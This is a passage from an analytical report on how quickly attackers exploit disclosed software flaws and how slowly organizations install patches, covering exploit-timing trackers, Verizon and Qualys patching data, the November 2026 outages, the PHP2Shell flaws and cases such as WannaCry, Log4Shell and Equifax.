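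Rapid7 found that attackers exploited serious flaws an average of three days after public disclosure in the third quarter of 2026, though its sample included only 43 flaws. The table compares these results with those of the Zero Day Clock, a website that published the most alarming figure of 2026.

| Tracker | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws in the sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First known attack | Exploited flaws Mandiant tracks | Mean of −7 days (2025, estimate) |
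| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of an attack | All flaws new to its list, old and recent | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Public disclosure | Exploitation | 43 serious flaws | Mean of 3 days (third quarter of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE publication | Attack or available exploit, depending on the definition | About 3,500 flaws with a known exploit | Mean of under 20 hours (2026) |

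The exposure window depends heavily on which tracker is used. In the worked example, 30 percent of systems never get the patch, and the unpatched share of the rest halves every 14 days. An attack on day 3 would therefore come when 90 percent of systems are exposed, compared with 31 percent on day 80.

### The "under 20 hours" figure

The average of under 20 hours became widely known through a briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which took it from Sergej Epp's Zero Day Clock. The site's yearly median fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021 and four hours in 2024, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber (2026).

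Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, sharply criticized the site a few weeks before the briefing came out. He works on a competing commercial database, VulnDB, and is rude about several of the Clock's supporters, but his technical complaints are good. The site defined time to exploit in two ways, as the time until a confirmed attack and as the time until an exploit became available, which may happen without an attack. The data for 2018 were thin because hardly anyone was then keeping lists of exploited flaws, so the long early times that make the later fall so steep are doubtful.

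His most serious objection is that the Clock started counting from the day the US government's vulnerability database published the CVE entry, which can be well after the flaw became public. Say a software maker announces a flaw and releases the patch on Monday, attackers start exploiting the flaw on Wednesday, and the database entry appears on Friday. The Clock would record −2 days and count the flaw as a zero-day, although the patch had been out for two days when the attacks began. Jericho found 320 zero-days for 2024 on the Clock and 89 in VulnDB. The Zero Day Clock's own list of limitations includes late publication as a source of spurious negative values.

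StackHawk defends the numbers by pointing out that the Clock's average is trimmed, meaning that it leaves out the most extreme values at both ends. It wrongly argues that such an average can only be negative if most of the attacks came before disclosure. For example, if three of ten flaws are attacked 100 days before disclosure and the other seven 20 days after it, dropping the highest and lowest values leaves an average of −10 days, even though 70 percent of the attacks came after disclosure.

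By September 2026, the front page of the Zero Day Clock had changed to lead with separate running totals of disclosed and exploited flaws and a warning not to divide one by the other. One chart followed each year's flaws for the same length of time, 90 days. That removes another distortion in comparisons between years, since a flaw from 2018 has had eight years to be attacked and a flaw from 2026 only a few months.

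The Cloud Security Alliance was more careful than many who repeated its figure. It said in its briefing that faster exploitation had not yet brought a proportional increase in harm, and that many of the worst recent incidents involved stolen credentials, deception or compromised suppliers. A separate web page, also titled *Zero Day Clock*, reproduces the passage.

### Whether more flaws have meant more attacks

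AI is finding many software flaws, but attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Software makers and researchers disclosed 49,972 vulnerabilities in 2025, and the security-response association FIRST put its median forecast for 2026 at about 59,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). The 2026 count passed 100,000 on November 13, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). VulnCheck's Josh Bressers said that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent, in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

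Researchers at Cisco Talos concluded in October that AI is uncovering a backlog of flaws in old, widely used code, that most of these flaws are of no practical use to an attacker, and that disclosures will fall once the backlog is gone. Rosendahl (2026) writes in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* that disclosures had risen 105 percent in a year, but additions to the American government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities had risen only 37 percent, after a 30 percent rise the year before. Dontje (2026) adds in *There's only so much code* that attackers had exploited just three of the 975 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's September release. Flaws found by AI don't seem unusually dangerous either, since VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, about the same rate as for all flaws.

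Talos is right that discovery is not exploitation, but the falling share of exploited flaws is weak evidence about harm, because discovering many flaws that nobody exploits lowers the share without preventing any attacks. The number of flaws attackers use matters more to a hospital, and that number rose. Google's analysts, who count more strictly than VulnCheck, recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, as Help Net Security reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Among those that Google rates as high-risk, the count rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate. Google warns in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that with numbers this small, a single campaign or a cluster of disclosures can move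 the monthly figures.

The analysts suspect that most of the growth came from flaws that already had a patch, possibly because AI makes it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack. Defensive research can contribute to this. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, with five more groups doing so within a week. In Rosendahl's own figures, a third of the newly cataloged exploited flaws date from 2025 or earlier, which he reads as a sign of unfinished patching.

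VulnCheck's half-year data stop in June, before GLM-5.3 put strong hacking abilities into an open-weight model, so they mostly describe the period when defenders had the head start. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. VulnCheck found nearly 500 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, so Bressers's 1,363 by mid-November would mean a steep rise in the autumn if he counted in the same way. It is unclear from the Reuters story that quotes him whether he did.

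Counts of victims would be better evidence than counts of flaws. Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026) reports that Rapid7 counted 1,112 American ransomware victims listed on criminal gangs' websites in the third quarter of 2026, up 26 percent from 881 in the second. But this is only one quarter's increase, and Talos has found that ransomware tends to increase later in the year. Gangs also choose whom to list, often to press victims who have not paid, and nothing in the figures ties the increase to AI.

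### Attacks that nobody has noticed

All of these counts leave out attacks that nobody has detected. The Zero Day Clock's front page gives this caveat about the honeypots it draws on, which are decoy machines that record attempts to break in. They have recorded attempts to use only a quarter of the flaws known to be exploited, and only 2 percent of those in operating systems.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, and in 44 percent of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. Spies try to stay hidden, and in Mandiant's espionage cases they went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. Those who used a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days.

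In ITPro, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam considered whether state hackers might already be using AI to find zero-days on a large scale without being caught. Because so many defensive researchers are looking for the same flaws, he thought it more likely that the models are not yet good enough to do this. That is a reasonable guess, but the counts from autumn 2026 can't confirm it. An espionage campaign could easily be missing from them, although a large wave of AI-driven ransomware would have shown up fairly soon.

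## How long organizations take to install patches

Attackers still mostly use known flaws, so the number of organizations they can break into depends heavily on *patch latency*, the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system. Carelessness causes part of the delay, but even an organization that intends to install a patch must first do a lot of work, much of which involves waiting for others.

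### From release to installation

A hospital can't fix a flaw in the server that stores its X-ray images until the supplier releases a patch and someone at the hospital hears about it. Hospitals buy software from many companies, each with its own way of announcing fixes. If the flaw is in a component such as a database, the supplier also has to build the corrected component into its own product before it can release a patch.

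The hospital's technical staff then look for every affected machine. They need an accurate list of the equipment and who is responsible for each item. A server that a research group set up for itself probably won't be on the list. In ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, Daniel Bechenea of the security company Pentest-Tools counts organizations without such lists among those most at risk.

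Next, organizations decide how urgent the patch is compared with the others released that week. They consider how serious the flaw is, whether an attacker could reach the server from the internet, and whether anyone is already exploiting it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which helps with the last question.

Testing means installing the patch on a spare copy of the system and checking that doctors can still open their images. This may take an afternoon, or weeks if the hospital has no spare copy and has to ask the supplier. Then the server has to restart, and someone has to agree to the interruption because the emergency department needs X-rays at all hours. If the hospital restarts its servers once a month, a patch that comes out on a random day waits about two weeks on average, even if every other step is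 instant.

Installing the patch is often the quickest step, but it can be laborious. To repair Microsoft's email gateways after an outage in November 2026, engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the patch, restart it again and return it to use, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Finally, staff scan the machines again to find those that were switched off or on which the installation failed.

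Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout says in ITPro that the organizations that patch fastest have fewer unknown machines and fewer people who must approve a change. They also divide their networks into sections, which limits the damage a bad patch can do.

### Measured delays

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, publishes the best-known figures in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report. For the 2026 edition, it examined how more than 13,000 organizations had dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalog. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* report that the results were worse than a year earlier.

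| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Cataloged flaws that organizations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Cataloged flaws the median organization had to fix | 11 | 16 |
| Exploited flaws as a share of known ways into victims' networks | 20% | 31% |

The new data end in October 2025, before AI models began finding flaws in large numbers, so the flood of AI discoveries can't explain the decline. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws that needed fixing. Its own figures fit that explanation well, since 38 percent of 11 and 26 percent of 16 both come to about four. The typical organization seems to have completely fixed about as many flaws in one year as in the other while its list grew by half. (This is rough arithmetic, because the percentages pool all the organizations and the counts are medians.)

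Verizon's 26 percent counts only the flaws that organizations fixed completely. They partly fixed another 58 percent and left 16 percent untouched, according to the technology site Blizine (2026). A hospital that patches 99 of its 100 affected machines has only partly fixed the flaw. If every machine independently had a 99 percent chance of getting a patch, an office with 10 machines would completely fix a flaw 90 percent of the time, one with 100 machines 37 percent of the time, and one with 1,000 almost never. Large organizations therefore score lower on this measure than small ones that patch at the same rate. The measure is still useful because an attacker may need only one unpatched machine.

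The security company Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, counts each flaw on each machine separately. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes more than a billion such records from four annual rounds. For each flaw, Qualys started the clock when CISA added it to the catalog and then checked every week what share of the affected machines remained open to it. After 28 days the share was 35 percent in 2025, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent stayed open with no fix in prospect, which amounts to roughly 47 million cases of a known exploited flaw on a particular machine. (Why some machines never get a patch is a separate problem from slowness.)

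### What a median leaves out

Abbasi also reports that the median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it held steady at nine days. This median covers only completed fixes, so it can be nine days even while 35 percent of flaws are still open after four weeks. It is also measured from when a scanner detects the flaw, so it leaves out machines that nobody scans.

Verizon's figure of 43 days also needs careful reading. Organizations completely fixed only 26 percent of the flaws, so 43 days can't be the time they took to completely fix half of them. The figure must either leave out unfinished work or count something less than a complete fix.

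The total number of days that machines spend exposed is a better measure of the opportunity for attackers. Qualys' *Threat Research Report* (2026) puts this total at 33,000 exposure-days for Follina, a Microsoft flaw from 2022. About 80 percent of these fell outside the initial burst of patching that managers see on their dashboards. Machines that manual work fails to reach stay exposed four to five times as long as the median.

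The Qualys figures can also be used to check the earlier worked example, which assumed a floor of 30 percent and a half-life of 14 days. With a floor of 9 percent and Abbasi's 35 percent at day 28, the same formula gives a half-life of about 15 days. An attack on day 3 could then reach 89 percent of machines, almost the same as in the example, but an attack on day 80 could reach only about 12 percent, compared with 31 percent in the example. IT Brief New Zealand reports a similar result from an earlier Qualys analysis, in which 33 percent of vulnerable machines were still unpatched after 21 days and 12 percent after 90.

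But the match is only approximate, because CISA may list a flaw long after the patch came out. Owners had patched 12 percent of the 2025 cases before CISA listed the flaw.

The number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and organizations did not keep up even though they closed more of them than ever. Abbasi argues from this that more staff, tools or process improvements cannot close the gap and that only automated patching will. He adds that Verizon's analysts suggest the data may show a "speed of light", a limit on how fast any process that relies on human triage and approvals can go.

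Qualys sells automated patching, and some of the growth may reflect more scanning. Abbasi's own account also gives reasons to doubt that there is a fixed limit. Patching got faster in 2023 and again in 2024. A minority of organizations also consistently do better than the rest, mainly because they decide for themselves which flaws attackers are likely to use and start patching days or weeks before CISA lists them.

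### Which organizations and machines are slowest

Organizations do give more priority to patching equipment that faces the internet. Verizon's 2025 report found that they fully fixed about 54 percent of the flaws in devices at the edge of the network, such as the gateways that let employees connect from home, according to SecurityWeek, compared with 38 percent of cataloged flaws overall. But edge devices were also a frequent target, involved in 22 percent of breaches that began with an exploited flaw.

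Organizations were slowest to patch programmers' tools, according to *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) by Tenable, another security company. Next slowest were software that runs several virtual computers on one machine, and then programs for managing computers remotely. In nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines remained unfixed, which is much worse than the Qualys result. This may be partly because Tenable averages within product categories, whereas flaws in very common programs, many of which update themselves, probably dominate a count of individual machines.

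Tenable (2025) examined 17 flaws in edge devices, using more than 160 million data points, and found that patching often lagged by months and that the delay varied by industry. There is less evidence on how patching varies with an organization's size. Small organizations have fewer machines to patch, which should help them, but they may have nobody responsible for doing it. They are also likely to be missing from these studies, since Qualys and Tenable get their data from organizations that use vulnerability scanners. A clinic without a scanner, for example, isn't counted in the 35 percent. The published figures therefore probably overstate how quickly trailing-edge organizations patch, and these organizations matter most to the objection from slow defenses.

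### Why waiting can be rational

The risk that a patch will itself cause an outage is highest on the day of release, when few other customers have tried it. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie and colleagues (2002) weighed that risk against the risk of attack. As days pass, other customers run into the defects and the maker withdraws or corrects the bad patches, so the expected loss from installing falls. Meanwhile, more attackers learn to use the flaw, so the expected loss from not installing rises. They concluded that an administrator should install the patch when the first loss falls below the second. Using data on past patches, they found that 10 and 30 days after release were good times to install.

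A simplified example with invented numbers shows how earlier attacks change that advice. Suppose a bad patch costs an organization $100,000 in downtime and a break-in costs $1 million. The chance that the patch is bad is 10 percent on the day of release and halves every week. Waiting the first week therefore saves $5,000 in expected losses, the second $2,500, and the third $1,250. Once attacks have begun, each further week without the patch carries a 0.2 percent chance of a break-in, an expected loss of $2,000, so the organization should wait another week only if doing so saves more than that.

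| Attacks begin | Weekly chance of a break-in | Chance of a bad patch on release | Best day to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 28 | 0.2% | 10% | 28 |
| Day 0 | 0.2% | 10% | 14 |
| Day 0 | 0.8% | 10% | 0 |
| Day 0 | 0.8% | 30% | 7 |

In this example, the best waiting time halves if attacks come earlier. If attackers also become four times as active, the organization should install patches at once. In the last row, software makers rush out fixes and three times as many are bad, so waiting a week becomes sensible again, even under heavy attack.

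According to Google, attackers who exploited an already patched flaw in 2023 did so within a month of the patch more than half the time. Thirty days is therefore too long to wait to patch a flaw that attackers are going to use. Waiting does no harm for the great majority of flaws, which attackers never use, but administrators have to guess which flaws those are.

If an organization keeps good backups and can undo a bad patch within about an hour, cutting the cost from $100,000 to $20,000, the best day to install the patch in the second row moves from day 14 to day 0. The organization can also install the patch on a few machines first, or block access to the vulnerable service while it waits. It can't safely assume that other customers will find the defects, because if everyone waits, nobody learns anything during the delay.

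### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier, according to a Qualys count reported in The Business Times. Microsoft bundles its Windows fixes into a cumulative monthly update, so administrators did not have to install 1,200 separate patches. But the more changes an update contains, the more can go wrong. If one change breaks an organization's billing software, the administrator usually has to accept the whole update or go without all of its fixes.

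In the same month, a series of prominent systems failed within six days, and several officials and experts blamed hurried patching. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said in The Business Times that emergency patches were going into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. WPXI's *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* quotes a statement by Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who said that AI had created pressure to fix flaws immediately and "often all at once". He thought the evidence pointed "toward legitimate efforts to secure our systems". The affected organizations' accounts support hurried patching as the cause of at most one of the failures.

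Microsoft's outage came first, on November 12. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that email and the services that depend on it were down for almost 24 hours, and that British hospitals canceled some operations. Microsoft traced the failure to a defect in a fix for the gateway servers that handle its email traffic, but it had not rushed the fix out. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna says the company introduced the change in July, spread it gradually over several weeks, and then ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The defect caused a failure only when extra traffic from Teams, the company's meeting software, reached the gateways while about 14 percent of their capacity was out of service. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor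 cores. Lamanna did not describe the change as a security fix, and Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI tools as causes.

The case also fits poorly with the timing argument. Beattie and colleagues assumed that defects in a patch are found as other people use it, but this defect stayed hidden through three months of worldwide use, so waiting 10 or even 30 days would have made no difference.

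On November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for almost five hours after excess traffic overwhelmed old network equipment and made communications unstable at 17 of its 22 main control centers. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that FAA contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router at a radio site in Arkansas. Patching had no apparent part in the failure. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, saw no sign of AI-related problems, Berger and Rose (2026) report in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*.

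Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that on November 30 L3Harris blamed the ground stop on an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fiber. Other parties soon disputed that explanation. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that an analysis by the router maker Cisco found L3Harris had put routers with a certain broadcasting feature in the wrong part of the network. Bedford told Congress that the fiber line the technician was connecting also had a fault. Whichever explanation is right, the cause was an equipment upgrade, and the article calls the autumn's outages unrelated.

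Less is known about JPMorgan Chase, where payments slowed for several hours on November 16. According to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, the bank blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the problem to a software release the bank had rolled out that day. Apple's App Store and music service failed on November 17 after what the company called an internal update, WPXI reports. Either change might have included security fixes, but neither company said so, and both often install new software for other reasons.

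The outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) is the only one that an official tied to a particular security patch. One of the agency's classified internal networks failed on November 17, during what the agency described only as scheduled routine maintenance. In Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, says the agency had been patching serious flaws found in PHP the previous month, and some systems did not come back up as expected. Cox Media Group's *NSA internal communication system down* (2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal source who said a software patch was under way, though a New York Times source said the network had been unstable for weeks.

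If Clayton is right, the patch caused the outage, but it is less clear that haste did. The fixes for PHP had come out in October, so the agency may have waited weeks to install them. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, guessed that applying several patches together had brought the network down.

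Clayton told Congress the next day that there was no indication the outages were related. This is consistent with his remarks about the NSA, and even with Warner's theory, since separate organizations could break their own systems under the same pressure to patch. Showing that this was happening would require comparing the rate of failed patches in November with the rate in earlier months. An administrator deciding how long to wait before installing a patch also needs to know the failure rate, which can't be estimated from five famous outages.

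## Why old vulnerabilities persist for years

An administrator may wait ten days to see whether a patch breaks other people's systems before installing it, but some machines never get the patch at all. These machines are the never-patched share in the patching formula, about 9 percent of the cases in Abbasi's data.

Many of these machines run *end-of-life software*, which is software whose maker no longer issues regular security fixes. With no update to install, the owner has to move to a newer version, and programs written for the old version may not run on it. For example, a clinic's booking page might depend on a ten-year-old version of a programming language. To fix a flaw in the language, the clinic may first have to pay somebody to rewrite a page that has always worked.

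Other machines go unpatched because everyone has forgotten them. In others, the flawed program is part of a larger product. A firewall, for example, usually contains a small web server for changing its settings. The firewall's owner may not know what software that server runs, and can't replace it without the maker's help. If the maker has closed or stopped supporting the model, the flaw stays until somebody unplugs the device.

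Sonu Shankar of Phosphorus says in SC Media's *Botnets driving attacks on PHP servers, IoT devices, cloud gateways* that 26 percent of connected devices, such as cameras and printers, are end-of-life. Phosphorus sells security for these devices, so it has an interest in a high number. But SC Media also reports that in 2025 botnets (networks of hijacked machines) were still spreading through flaws with CVE numbers from 2017, 2021 and 2022.

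### PHP2Shell

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

Both flaws come from the way PHP stops a page request that uses too much memory. OVHcloud's *php2shell* explains that PHP jumps to the end of the request and cleans up. In one flaw, this happens while PHP is still preparing the request, so it cleans up half-finished data as though the data were complete. An attacker can trigger this by uploading a file of a calculated size. The other flaw leaves data from one request in memory, where the next request can reach it.

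The faulty code dates from 2012 or earlier, according to Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers had known of the problem for two years. They did not think it urgent, and they debated how to fix it without breaking third-party extensions. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, adds that the bugs researchers found in 2024 seemed impossible to exploit. The security firm Calif later built working exploits with help from AI.

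Talos judges that most flaws found by AI are useless to attackers, but this is less reassuring when flaws go unfixed for years. A useless flaw can become dangerous two years later if a better model finds a way to exploit it.

On October 21, a web server owner's options depended on which version of PHP the server ran. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists ready-made updates for versions 8.2 to 8.5. The maintainers made an exception for the unsupported versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 and published a minimal fix, but only as source code that somebody had to build into PHP. They published no fix for versions older than 7.4.

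The security company Censys continuously scans the internet and kept a public dashboard of the results. Censys counts *services*, which are programs that answer at a particular internet address. The figures below come from IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* and Entrevue (2026).

| | October 26 | October 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Services that had moved from a vulnerable to a fixed version | 9.9 million | 12.4 million |
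| Services still reporting a vulnerable version | 32.4 million | 29.6 million |
| PHP services that hid their version | 57% | 61% |

About 4.3 million services moved to a fixed version on October 22 and as many again on October 23, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Those two days account for almost nine tenths of all the services patched by October 26. Censys saw only 346,000 more in the 24 hours before the October 26 count. That period was mostly a Sunday, which exaggerates the slowdown, but the average over the next four days was still only about 625,000 a day, a seventh of the peak.

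Owners who had a ready-made update installed it fairly quickly. By October 26, nearly 75 percent of services on PHP 8.5, the newest version, had the fix, as did 64 percent on 8.4 and just under half on 8.3 and 8.2. Across supported versions, 11 million services had the fix and 8.8 million did not. That works out to a half-life of about four days, much shorter than the roughly 15 days in the Qualys data.

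But about 24 million of the 43 million services that revealed their version ran PHP 8.1 or older. The most common version was 7.4.33, with 6.7 million services, and 1.6 million ran 5.6.40, which came out in 2019. Even if everyone with a ready-made update had installed it overnight, more than half of the visible services would still have reported a vulnerable version. On November 19, four weeks after the release, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that more than half still reported one. By then the maintainers were about to publish another round of critical fixes.

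### What the count leaves out

Censys judges whether a server is vulnerable by the version number it reports, which can be misleading. To avoid breaking other software, Linux distributors often add a fix to the old version of a program without changing its number. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) gives the example of Ubuntu 24.04, a common edition of Linux, which still reports PHP 8.3.6 when fully patched, so Censys would count it as vulnerable. This may partly explain the poor result for PHP 8.3. Some of the 24 million services on older versions were certainly safe too, because several suppliers fixed those versions in the same way.

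More than half of all PHP services don't report their version. Tom's Hardware says many administrators turned off version reporting after the flaws became public, to make attacks harder, which probably explains why the hidden share grew between the two readings. Those administrators are likely to have patched as well. If so, the services that still report a version belong disproportionately to people who weren't paying attention, and a larger share of all PHP services has been patched than the dashboard suggests.

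The number of exposed systems also depends on whether one counts services, machines or websites. A single machine can answer at many addresses, so it can be counted as many services. The search engine Shodan found only about 884,000 machines on PHP 8.1 or older, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*, compared with Censys's 24 million services. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives estimates of two million to more than five million exposed machines. A count of websites would be different again, since one server may hold more than a thousand.

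These problems affect the dashboard's figures at any one time much more than the trend, so it is decent evidence that patching slowed sharply after two days but poor evidence of how many machines an attacker could still get into.

### Central updating by hosting companies

Most small organizations rent space on a web server that they share with hundreds of other customers. The hosting company manages the server and controls its PHP installation.

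The French company OVHcloud had about 5,000 such servers, hosting more than six million websites, and let customers choose any of 15 PHP versions. Eight of these versions had no official fix. The official fix for newer versions ran to nearly 3,000 lines and did not fit the old ones, so OVHcloud's engineers wrote their own for PHP 5.3 to 7.3. They ran PHP's automated tests, then reviewed one another's work and found two defects the tests had missed. They installed the fix in stages. A bakery with a website from 2014 got the fix without doing anything, and its site kept the PHP version it was written for.

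The Czech hosting company Webglobe describes a similar experience in an article it sponsored on Lupa.cz. It updated the supported versions on 1,200 servers in about three hours and started on most of the older ones the same evening, using fixes by the software packager Ondřej Surý. Webglobe had to write its own fixes for the oldest versions, which took until the next day. The other updates also ran into problems. Surý's download servers were overloaded, and the engineers temporarily dropped a little-used extension from one old version to avoid delaying its update.

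Both companies are advertising, and nobody outside them seems to have checked their claims. Still, the method removes the main obstacles described above, because customers don't have to hear about the flaw, find the affected machine or rewrite an old program. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, offered another kind of central protection by giving all its customers, including non-paying ones, rules against the known attacks.

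Customers who rent and run a whole server had to do the work themselves. In *php2shell PHP Flaw* (2026), another hosting company says it updated its managed customers and told the rest that the flaw was theirs to handle. It also warned that newer versions of PHP can break an old website's themes and plugins, so upgrading in a panic carried its own risk. Among PHP addresses that revealed a version, Censys found 80 percent vulnerable at Hetzner and 83 percent at Contabo, two German companies that do much of their business in servers customers run themselves. These figures are again based on version numbers, so the true shares are lower, but they are consistent with self-managed servers lagging.

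Central updating has drawbacks. A customer on shared hosting can't patch early if the host is slow, and a host that keeps PHP 5.3 safe also removes the pressure to stop using it. OVHcloud tells its customers to move to a maintained version, but most probably won't, because they have just learned that their old one still works.

### Why few break-ins followed

Amazon's network of decoy machines recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the patch was released. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that more attempts followed from about 2 a.m. GMT on October 21, some 12 hours before the patch, after details had leaked on an internet forum. Amazon doesn't know how the first attacker learned of the flaws, or whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real system.

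Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and soon millions. Matúš Kosa, Webglobe's chief technology officer, is skeptical of such numbers. His company also saw thousands of suspicious requests and could have claimed to have stopped thousands of attacks, but most of the requests were scans by tools built to check whether servers were vulnerable.

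Two security companies also withdrew claims of successful attacks. On October 22, Sophos withdrew its report of a break-in at a customer, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Palo Alto Networks' research team retracted a claim about a European government. The first confirmed success came on October 24, against a decoy set up in the configuration that is easiest to attack. The time to exploit for PHP2Shell is therefore minus four days if an attempt that may not have worked counts, and plus three days otherwise.

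About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The most serious were on devices whose owners had little reason to think about PHP. According to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026), attackers took over 25 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea and stole passwords and private keys from them. The devices contained PHP, and their owners had left the settings page open to the internet.

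Whittaker concludes that a wave of mass hacks "was largely averted". He credits the months of secret preparation, in which the maintainers got fixes to the biggest hosts before the public release. He also credits the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. An attack has to match the target's build and memory settings and get past a protection that places code at random positions in memory. A researcher says in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) that most of the public exploits couldn't reliably get past this protection. Some organizations also took their websites down until they could patch, including Australia's national cyber agency, whose site carried its advice about the flaws.

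The difficulty of exploiting PHP2Shell was probably the main reason it didn't lead to mass takeovers. Early patches and shutdowns protected only the servers whose owners used them, yet millions of others stayed exposed for weeks without being taken over in large numbers. The difficulty may not last, since VulnCheck has already built an exploit that defeats the memory protection on several releases of PHP 8.4, and new exploits that appear to be AI-made have turned up since the patch. People who never update have been lucky so far, which is little evidence of how they would fare against a flaw that is easy to exploit.

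### WannaCry, Log4Shell and Equifax

The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 shows that computers can remain vulnerable even after a patch is available. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows that March. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA had developed for the flaw. On May 12, two months after the patch, attackers released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and health trusts, even though the health service's technology agency had told them in March and April to install the patch.

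Most of the health service machines that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, for which a patch was already available. People often blame the attack on Windows XP, which was end-of-life by then, but slow patching did more of the damage than a lack of available patches. This is the reverse of what the PHP dashboard would suggest. The reassuring accounts of PHP2Shell also warrant caution because they come from its first three weeks, and EternalBlue had not yet leaked three weeks after Microsoft released its patch.

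Log4Shell, from December 2021, shows how slowly a fix can spread when the flawed program is buried inside others. Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to record events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a certain line of text, for instance by typing that line into a login form. The maintainers had a fix within days, but Google researchers counted more than 35,000 published Java packages that were affected. Most of these used Log4j only through other components, often several layers down, and each layer had to update before the next one could.

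A US government review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies of Log4j would be around for a decade or longer. In late 2023, the security company Veracode found a version vulnerable to Log4Shell in 2.8 percent of the applications it scanned. Another 32 percent used an older generation of Log4j that had been unsupported since 2015 and had serious flaws of its own. Developers were also still adding vulnerable versions to new software. Sonatype, which runs the main public library of Java components, reported in 2024 that about 13 percent of Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions, three years after the fix.

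Some systems remain unpatched even when an official fix is available. In March 2025, when attackers were exploiting a 2024 PHP flaw on a large scale, Censys found 19,439 servers that were still potentially vulnerable to it. The search covered only PHP 8.1 to 8.3, all of which had received an official fix in June 2024.

One unpatched machine can be enough for an attacker. On March 7, 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, released a patch for a serious flaw. Two days later Equifax, an American credit bureau, told more than 400 employees to install it within 48 hours, a shorter time than almost any organization in the Verizon data took to patch. But according to later government investigations, the mailing list was outdated and omitted the people responsible for an old website where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. A scan the following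 week also missed the site.

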